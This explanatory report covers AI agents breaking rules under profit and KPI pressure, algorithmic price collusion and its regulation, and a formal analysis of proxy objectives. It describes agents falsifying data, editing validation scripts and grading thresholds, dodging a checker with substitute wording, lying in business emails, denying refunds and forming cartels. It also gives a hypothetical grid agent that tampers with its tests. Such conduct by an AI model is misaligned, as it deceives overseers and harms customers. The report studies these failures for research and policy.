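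Both versions keep the target, so the benchmark can't show how often the same agents would break the same rules without one. *DecepEval* (2026) does include a neutral condition, and agents deceived more often with inducements than without them in all three of its tasks. In one case, after being urged in its prompt to keep going and report success, an agent declared a credential revocation complete without the independent check that the procedure required.

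The setting of a task can affect how often agents commit violations more than how forcefully they are ordered to do it. When models prepared a journal submission, 66.7% of runs involved a violation, compared with 4.5% when they prepared a grant renewal with similar data and statistical thresholds. The two scenarios differ in their details, but a firm that tested its agent on the grant renewal would have learned little about how it would behave when preparing the journal submission.

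Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine of the models with their 2025 predecessors and found that the newer model had a lower violation rate in five families and a higher one in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20.

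Greater ability can help an agent cheat. In a scenario that demanded an 85% pass rate for students, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss ran the grading script and got the true figure, 71%. The 120-billion-parameter version read the script, saw that it could set the passing grade itself, and tried different values until everyone passed. But in the Qwen family, the larger model behaved better. It's therefore hard to predict whether El and Zou's results with 8-billion-parameter models would be stronger or weaker in the much larger models that run today's agents.

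### Recognising a violation afterwards

Li, Fung and colleagues also had each model judge its own runs. The models rated 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical, so ignorance of the rules can't explain most of the violations. The share ranged from 60.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 95.7% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

It is less clear that the models knew they were doing wrong at the time. The judging prompt contains a direct question about unethical behaviour, which the models don't get during the task, and a rubric that counts putting a KPI ahead of a constraint as a violation. Some logs do show a deliberate choice. In one, gpt-oss-120b found that its p-value of 0.018 missed the threshold of 0.01, noted that it could edit the file the validation script read, and wrote in 0.0045. But Qwen3.6-27B made up higher patient satisfaction scores without mentioning data integrity in its reasoning.

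This is fairly good news for action-level controls. If a model recognises most of its own violations when asked, a second copy reviewing the work as it happens might catch many of them, because the record contains the evidence and the reviewer has no target to meet.

### A simulated business run for profit

Profit is a more open-ended goal than a KPI, and closer to the shoe retailer's instruction. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, handling stock, prices and supplier negotiations. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung, working with Andon Labs, gave 20 models $500 each and the goal of maximising profit. They neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it.

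Agents fixed prices with competitors, denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, and invented company policies to avoid returns. They had to pay for the computing they used. In their logs, they go from deciding refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without looking at them.

Soltes called the misconduct deliberate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence of intent. The study covered 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents compete at one location. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they made a false factual claim, manipulated, threatened or proposed collusion. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and about 65% of them made false claims. The agents' reasoning was available for 218 of the misaligned emails.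 It showed a clear intention to do wrong in only 33 of them, mostly to collude, and in none of the 131 that made false claims.

These counts probably miss some intent, because the researchers could read only summaries of the agents' reasoning. In another 69 emails, the text looked harmless but the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. Some false claims may also have been careless. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73% of these cases, they had opened those records within the previous simulated day.

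Pressure only partly predicted misconduct. Agents with little stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, though the association was weaker when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, and misaligned emails became less common as the year went on.

Among newer Claude models, collusion fell and then rose again. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that, in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude in five Arena runs.

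Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model may treat customers worse when it has identified them as simulated, so cartel rates from a simulation are a poor guide to how often the same model would collude in a real market.

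### Changing the words of the instruction

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this conduct. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and *Andon Labs*, a guide to the company's tests, quotes an Arena prompt that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's office, the prompt asked for profits from "stocking it with popular products", according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. But the model and the customers also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

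Tests that change only the instruction are more useful. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which adding "avoid collusion" to an instruction to maximise profit lowered the average price from $1.55 to $1.47. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a separate benchmark in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst escalation across the models tested.

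But the KPI scenarios also stated their rules, and most models still broke them in at least a quarter of runs. One likely reason is that the recruiter can't follow its rules without missing its quota, while an agent that avoids collusion can still make a decent profit. Carlsmith's employee comparison suggests that a rule is easier to keep when the honest option is already good enough.

Changing what the target measures can matter as much as adding a rule. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The researchers found no misconduct when the agents' goal was net income. They then gave the two roasters a revenue target and a threat of replacement. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the rival firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5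 refused every such offer, but other models often accepted.

The accounting explains much of the temptation. A sale counts towards revenue on delivery, even if the goods come straight back, but it adds to net income only if the firm makes a profit. The simulation's closing accounts also remove most of the profit from such trades. The threat of replacement may also have contributed, since it came with the new target. The shoe retailer's instruction to "raise sales" is a revenue target, so it creates a similar temptation.

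### Broken rules and permitted acts

Most of the acts in these experiments broke a stated rule or a law. An accurate filter with access to the records would have stopped an agent from rewriting lab results or proposing a cartel. The experiments therefore support the claim that incentives weaken a model's restraint better than the claim that permitted actions add up to harm. Evidence for the second claim requires cases in which no single action breaks a rule, and only a few results come close.

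In one legal review scenario, GLM-5.1 had to flag risks in contracts, but a validation script rejected any report that contained terms such as "GDPR", "penalties" or "high risk". When its instructions included an incentive, the agent drew up a list of substitutes, such as "elevated concern" for "high risk", and its report passed. Each substitute was harmless on its own and much of the meaning survived, but a person searching for the usual terms would have missed the warnings. The judges scored this as a violation, so a filter that checked the report against its purpose could have caught it.

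The refund decisions are closer to a case where the harm comes only from many actions taken together. A shop may have good reason to refuse a refund, and a reviewer who saw one refusal might find nothing wrong with it. The harm lies in refusing nearly everyone without reviewing their requests. But Soltes and Jung's agents also invented policies, which a check on individual messages could catch.

Populist language in El and Zou's election task may be the best example of a change that reviewing individual outputs would miss. GPT-4o flagged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken" in 26.7% of Qwen's speeches before rejection fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. The rate rose for both models, with both training methods and both audiences, making this their most consistent result. A speech containing such phrases breaks no rule, and nobody could detect a shift of about three percentage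 points by reading a single speech. Whether the shift is harmful is a political judgement, since the simulated voters preferred these speeches. OpenAI does restrict this kind of training. It rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task, but let them train it for sales and social media.

Permitted acts could also cause harm through prices, but the Arena email study could not have detected this harm because its rules never flag an agent for raising, cutting or matching prices on its own.

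## Pricing algorithms, where each act is lawful

A shop may lawfully charge almost any price, and it may look at a competitor's price first. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but two shops that independently settle on a high price have generally broken no law, even if their customers pay as much extra as they would under a cartel. A filter that knew the law perfectly would approve each of these prices, so pricing is a cleaner test of the claim that permitted actions can add up to harm than the cartel emails and invented refund policies in the business simulations.

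Economists call this tacit collusion. They measure it against the competitive price, or Nash price, at which neither firm could earn more today by changing only its own price.

### Why a price cut stops paying

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran their experiments in a model market that is simple enough to work through by hand. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

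q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Three pairs of prices matter most.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.92 (what a monopolist owning both would charge) | $1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
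| $1.66 (A's best one-period cut) | $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Suppose both firms charge $1.92. If A maximizes only today's profit, it cuts its price to $1.66 and gains about 7.4. B's best reply is $1.55, A's best reply to that is $1.51, and the two prices fall towards $1.47, where both firms earn less than they did at $1.92.

If A expects the slide, the cut looks worse. Each period at $1.47 costs A about 11.5 compared with staying at $1.92. If a cut gains G once and then costs L in each of the next T periods, it doesn't pay as long as

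G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. With G = 7.4 and L = 11.5, a single period of price war is enough to deter A if δ is at least 0.65. If the war never ends, 0.39 is enough. Most businesses are far more patient than that from one week to the next.

### Learning it by trial and error

Human managers can work this out in advance. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would end up in the same place with no theory at all. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimated long-run values, one for each price p it could charge in each situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. After every period the algorithm revises the entry it has just used:

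Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, the maximum is the highest value in the table for s′, and α sets how fast the estimates change. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

With the numbers above, two such algorithms could come to keep prices high in the following way. In a random experiment, one cuts its price to $1.66 while the other charges $1.92. The other earns 30.5 if it drops to $1.55 and only 20.1 if it stays at $1.92, so its table soon comes to favour a low price after a rival's cut. The first algorithm then earns less in the periods after each cut. Because every update includes the value of the next situation, these lower earnings gradually reduce the value its table assigns to cutting. Random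 experiments also occasionally bring both prices back up, and the tables record the higher profits that follow. Neither algorithm needs to send a message or detect that the other exists.

Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms consistently learned to charge above the competitive level. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. This also happened when the firms had different costs or demand, when there were more of them, and when conditions were uncertain.

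Researchers still dispute why pricing algorithms arrive at high prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that several later studies attribute the high prices to how the algorithms learn rather than to punishment for undercutting, and that pricing agents using deep reinforcement learning settle nearer the competitive price. If the learning explanation is right, two algorithms may stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Customers would lose just as much, but more experimentation would bring prices down without anyone having to break up a pattern of retaliation.

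### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence is much scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available. A station might also adopt software because its local market is changing, which would confuse cause and effect. They therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on one station's local conditions.

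In an earlier working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. Software that merely set prices more skilfully should have helped stations without competitors too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. This pattern is consistent with tacit collusion, since one station can't keep prices up alone. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not see how the software set them.

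### Language models and the wording of the instruction

Q-learning algorithms need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models, which need no special training, would price the same way. Each firm's agent was a separate copy of GPT-4. It received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes to itself and set the next price. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was a computer. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

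Fish and colleagues gave the agents one of two instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each instruction. Agents with the second instruction charged about $1.69 on average by the end, well above the competitive price of $1.47. Agents with the first charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the maximum.

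The second instruction didn't give the agents new information. When asked whether undercutting usually sells more, agents with either instruction said yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed which considerations they acted on. Agents with the first instruction were more likely to write about avoiding price wars, and Fish and colleagues tested whether such thoughts affected prices. They rewound completed runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting, and had it choose a price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by about 4 cents on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

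Telling agents to prefer earlier profits also failed to fix the problem. It should have made a price war less of a deterrent, but prices averaged $1.685 with that addition and $1.689 without it, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The problem has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the instruction that had produced the highest prices, and its prices averaged $1.79.

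An action-level control seems to have nothing to block here, because the price is lawful and "avoid a price war" is ordinary business advice. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites work showing that monitoring agents' written reasoning misses this kind of collusion. It also cites proposals to audit prices by "regret", the profit a firm gave up by not choosing a better price. In the example above, a firm that stays at $1.92 has a regret of 7.4 per period. An auditor needs a long price history to measure regret, and a firm that is just bad at pricing will also have high regret.

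Instructions that lead pricing agents to collude can arise without anyone intending them. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which an automatic procedure repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profit. Without the revisions, agents already charged above the competitive level, but their prices were unstable. With them, prices became steadier, profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the agents behaved the same way in new markets. A retailer that tests instructions and keeps the most profitable one is using a simple version of this procedure.

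### Whether it survives outside a tidy experiment

Real competitors rarely run identical agents with identical goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents to see when collusion broke down. They used instructions to make an agent patient or short-sighted, and in some runs they hid the competitor's past prices from one of the two agents. Most experiments used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and some were repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

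| Pair of agents | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

The DeepSeek results also depended on the number of sellers. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a Q-learning algorithm, whose volatile prices it could not stabilise. The Q-learning algorithm had trained until its preferred prices stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. With daily price changes, that would take about 274 years, so few shops are likely to meet such a competitor.

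Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, which seems right for the DeepSeek model. The GPT-5-mini results support a weaker conclusion. Differences between the agents lowered prices there too, but mismatched GPT-5-mini agents still priced further above the competitive level than two perfectly matched DeepSeek agents. When the agents differed in ability, with a 32-billion-parameter model facing a 14-billion-parameter one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices still ended up 21% above the competitive level.

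Fish and colleagues also gave one of their two instructions to one firm and the other to its competitor. Both firms still charged above the competitive price, but the firm whose instruction mentioned undercutting earned more. Such a firm would have a reason to keep undercutting, so different instructions might weaken collusion over a longer period than the experiment covered.

### Forbidding collusion or changing what pays

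If an agent raises prices because that is profitable, someone could either tell it not to or make it less profitable. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared the two in the same model market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the instruction that had led to the highest prices. One group of agents received a warning that someone was monitoring the market. Another received no warning, but lost part of its profit when prices stayed high:

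adjusted profit = profit − φ × X

where φ is the chance of detection, which increases with the market price, and X is the overcharge the firm has built up so far. The agents saw only the reduced profit and never the formula. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they realised there was a penalty.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Institutional AI*, using a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. The firms collude when each takes one product and leaves the other to its competitor. Some agents received a written ban on collusion. For others, a program monitored production figures and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions from the market. Keppo and colleagues tested only a written instruction to avoid collusion.

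| Study | Measure | No restriction | Written rule or warning | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | Average price, as a share of the distance from competitive to monopoly | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Average price relative to competitive, two patient GPT-5-mini agents | +57% | −29% | not tested |

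Penalties worked better than words in both studies that tried them, but both results are weaker than they look in the table. Garra ran only seven markets per condition, so the gap between the warning and the penalty could be partly chance. A real regulator would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly. In the other study, the program fined firms for specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures used to define severe collusion in the results. Agents may have learned to keep those figures down without competing any harder. The program also told the agents each round where they stood and what penalties they faced, so they may have been responding to this new text as well as to the new payoffs.

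The evidence is mixed on whether a written rule works at all. Two of the studies tested GPT-5-mini and got opposite results. In the pricing market, telling it to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. In the production market, it colluded more with a written ban than without one. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that an agent easily recognizes keeping prices high as collusion but may see concentrating on the product it makes more cheaply as ordinary good business. A rule that pushes prices down to cost also leaves firms with almost no profit. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to give such an instruction, and that a regulator would struggle to verify it.

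Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the two-firm example, colluding adds about 11.5 per period. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the penalty has to be at least 115, or more than five periods of competitive profit. Garra draws on an economic model by Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however large the overcharge is, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price.

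Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. Prices fell below the new competitive benchmark in every run. Ordinary competition explains part of the drop, and a regulator can't easily create a new firm, but the result fits the finding that five sellers could not keep prices up.

### What the law restricts

Laws against price fixing apply to agreements, and two agents that merely react to each other's prices haven't made one. Recent American cases and statutes have focused on the information and software that competitors share.

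RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government alleged that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. The settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent. RealPage could train its models on confidential data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate the effect of location more finely than by state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025) adds that RealPage could not make identical recommendations to different owners in the same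 local market.

These terms limit the information available to the software and how far one recommendation can spread, without making any particular rent unlawful. A landlord who independently decides to charge a high rent may still do so. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages, according to Newsday, and lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee continued.

Keppo and colleagues' experiment, which hid one firm's price history, gives some support to limits on data. But they hid prices that competitors could normally see, while the RealPage settlement covers confidential information. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested colluded using only each other's visible prices. If every landlord ran a separate agent that read public listings, the settlement's terms would not stop those agents from colluding in the same way.

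California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as those with at least two users that take competitors' data into account. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that this includes publicly available data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

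Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal, because it still requires conspiracy or coercion. The law's larger effect may be on lawsuits. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a plaintiff only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and does not have to rule out that the firms acted independently. Tenants or shoppers who see prices rise together after several sellers adopt the same tool should find it easier to start a case. They would still have to prove an agreement to win, and two separate agents that learned to avoid price wars would not have made one. It is unclear whether two shops that write their own instructions for the same general-purpose language model are using a common pricing algorithm.

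New York's law, A1417B, is narrower than California's. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, contrasts California's law, which applies to every kind of market, with several state and city measures on algorithmic recommendations for residential rents, including New York's.

### The cost of restricting pricing tools

Software that helps sellers match each other's prices can also help one of them undercut the rest. A small shop may need to track a larger competitor's prices to discover that it can profitably charge less, and a rule against using competitors' data could prevent this. The California law raises a similar concern for firms that never meant to collude. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on ‘Coercive’ Uses* (2025) warns that both makers and users of pricing tools face new legal risk because it is unclear what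 counts as coercion. A software company might drop a feature that automatically applies its price recommendations, even if it mostly saves users work.

Limits on data can also hurt the customers they are meant to protect. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which limiting what competing firms could learn about consumers made those consumers worse off. They recommend distinguishing data that helps sellers coordinate from data that helps them tailor prices to buyers, but some data does both. For example, a landlord can use records of what tenants actually paid to learn both what competitors charge and what renters are willing to pay.

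Online marketplaces can also act without changing the pricing software, by showing lower-priced sellers more prominently. Keppo and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can destabilise collusion among pricing algorithms. A seller that cuts its price then gains more customers, so it takes a longer or harsher price war to deter the cut. That research used Q-learning algorithms, and language-model agents might respond differently.

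## Why a safe objective is hard to write, and what weaker optimisation buys

The penalty in Garra's pricing experiment worked because Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly and deduct the overcharge from each agent's profit. A shoe retailer has no formula that covers everything it wants besides sales. It could penalise misleading emails and unfair refund refusals, but a capable agent might still find a profitable harm that nobody had listed.

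Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalise this worry in a set of theorems about outcome-based objectives, which score results and not the actions that led to them. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective of this kind tends to produce catastrophic results unless the designer has supplied an impractical amount of information. They also prove that a very crude objective can still be useful if the agent optimises it less strongly.

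### A power grid and two baselines

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designer scores it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer can rule out both tricks once someone has spotted them, but can't list every possible trick in advance.

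In the formal model, a policy π is a complete way of behaving, and an outcome o is the whole history that follows from it. The environment ρ* gives the probability ρ*(o | π) that a policy leads to an outcome. The true reward r*(o), between −1 and 1, measures how much the designer wants that outcome. The agent never sees r*. It maximises a proxy r̂(o), such as one based on the outage count, and knows the environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing what the environment will make possible.

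The proxy can be hand-written code, a model trained on human choices, or a score derived from a written constitution. Its closest match among the three meanings of "objective" is the training reward, with the added assumption that the agent actually maximises that score.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and stay on the floor, which is useless but harmless. They call this baseline the contemporary value, V₀, because it represents the world before anyone deploys the AI. For the grid, it is the value of human operators running it as they do now. Random edits by a coding agent would barely change that value, since the agent needs some skill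 even to get a code change accepted.

In the other baseline, the agent is highly capable but its reward is unrelated to what the designer wants. Suppose an untrained network scores camera images, and a superintelligent robot does everything it can to produce the highest-scoring image. The world it creates would probably look nothing like ours. The expected true reward in this case is the primordial value, V̄, which is assumed to be close to zero and far below V₀.

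Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated objective. An agent that deliberately worked against the designer could do more damage than this. Under this definition, the danger comes from competence, because an agent that knows nothing leaves the grid as it was.

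### How much information a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 concerns an agent whose expected true reward is at least V†. For such an agent,

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer describes this in a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long.

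On the right, D measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability a and the other with probability b:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The remaining term, p, is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring about exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

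Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated-reward term, V̄ + σ̄/2, is 0.001. Then D = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), which is about 4 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives the minimum for the whole proxy.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information in a safe proxy |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | about 4,000 bits (500 bytes) |
| One in a million | about 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
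| One in a billion | about 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte) |
| One in a trillion | about 4 trillion bits (half a terabyte) |

Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues show this with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million boxes. The environment opens one box, and the agent can reach only the outcomes inside it. The designer has to write the proxy before learning which box will open. To meet a threshold of 0.5, the outcome that the proxy scores highest in each box must be safe in at least half of the boxes. This takes an average of about 4 bits per box, or about 4 million bits in total.

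It can also be seen as a contingency plan in which the agent works down a list of safe outcomes until it finds one it can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent will go through about a million on average.

The strength of the theorem depends mostly on attainability. Making attainability a thousand times smaller raises D a thousandfold, while shrinking the unrelated-reward term by the same factor, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only raises D from about 4 bits to 9.

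Half a megabyte is roughly the text of a novel, which is not a prohibitive amount. For comparison, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge answers using about 164,000 examples, each scored from 0 to 9. A score with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so all the scores carried at most about 545,000 bits, a seventh of the requirement at one in a million. But the judges started as language models trained on a great deal of human writing, and whatever they learned from it about people's wishes also counts towards the requirement, so half a megabyte might already be met. Half a terabyte of information specifically about what the designer wants would be much harder to supply.

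Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger still. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records. However, D depends on how many bits are needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough, however long the records were. D would reach terabytes per outcome only if safe records were astronomically rare. They may be that rare among all conceivable records, since most random strings of log data don't describe a working grid. But most of those strings don't describe anything that could happen either.

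A proxy can meet the bound and still be unsafe. The grid's designer could supply a terabyte of preferences about how to format log files and never mention the safety thresholds. The theorem can be used to rule out proxies that contain too little information, but not to show that a proxy is safe.

### Whether one outcome tells us about another

Assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent raises the requirement more than any other assumption. An agent that learned a blackout on Tuesday is bad would then learn nothing about whether a blackout on Wednesday is bad. People and trained reward models generalise far better than this.

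Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help the designer. They assume an environment with no randomness, in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group of similar outcomes is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the requirement doesn't fall.

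Under the opposite assumption, whether one outcome is attainable is independent of whether the others are. If each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The requirement then falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, and Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

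A broad group of outcomes can include some that are much worse than others. An agent can almost always reach some outcome without a blackout, for example, but a grid can avoid blackouts at ruinous expense. The group would have to be split into smaller groups of about equally desirable outcomes, which would be harder to reach.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what the environment makes attainable. People have spent a century building electricity grids so that the outcomes they want are easy to reach. This gives a designer an advantage that the model leaves out, although a very capable agent might also reach outcomes that nobody built the grid to allow.

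### Goodhart's law and moderate pressure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Marklund and colleagues present Theorem 1 as a formal version of this law. But how badly the measure fails depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent selects whatever scores highest.

Suppose the grid's operators have 1,000 maintenance plans that look equally good in advance. Of these, 899 change nothing and score 0 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another 100 make real improvements and score 1 on both. The last plan loosens the safety thresholds, so it scores 2 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward. An agent that maximises the proxy will choose the last plan.

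One remedy is to make the agent pay for departing from a base policy P₀, which here picks each plan with equal probability. The agent chooses its own probabilities P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − Σ P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the base policy. λ is the optimisation pressure. The agent does best by multiplying each plan's original probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

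| Pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Chance of the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 58% |
| 8 | 1.97 | −0.93 | 97% |

The true reward peaks near λ = 3, at almost five times its starting value, and then collapses. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a designer who could see only the proxy would have no reason to stop at 3. Even at the peak, the agent chooses the dangerous plan about one time in eight. That is too risky for a power grid, so an acceptable λ would have to differ from the one that gives the highest average true reward.

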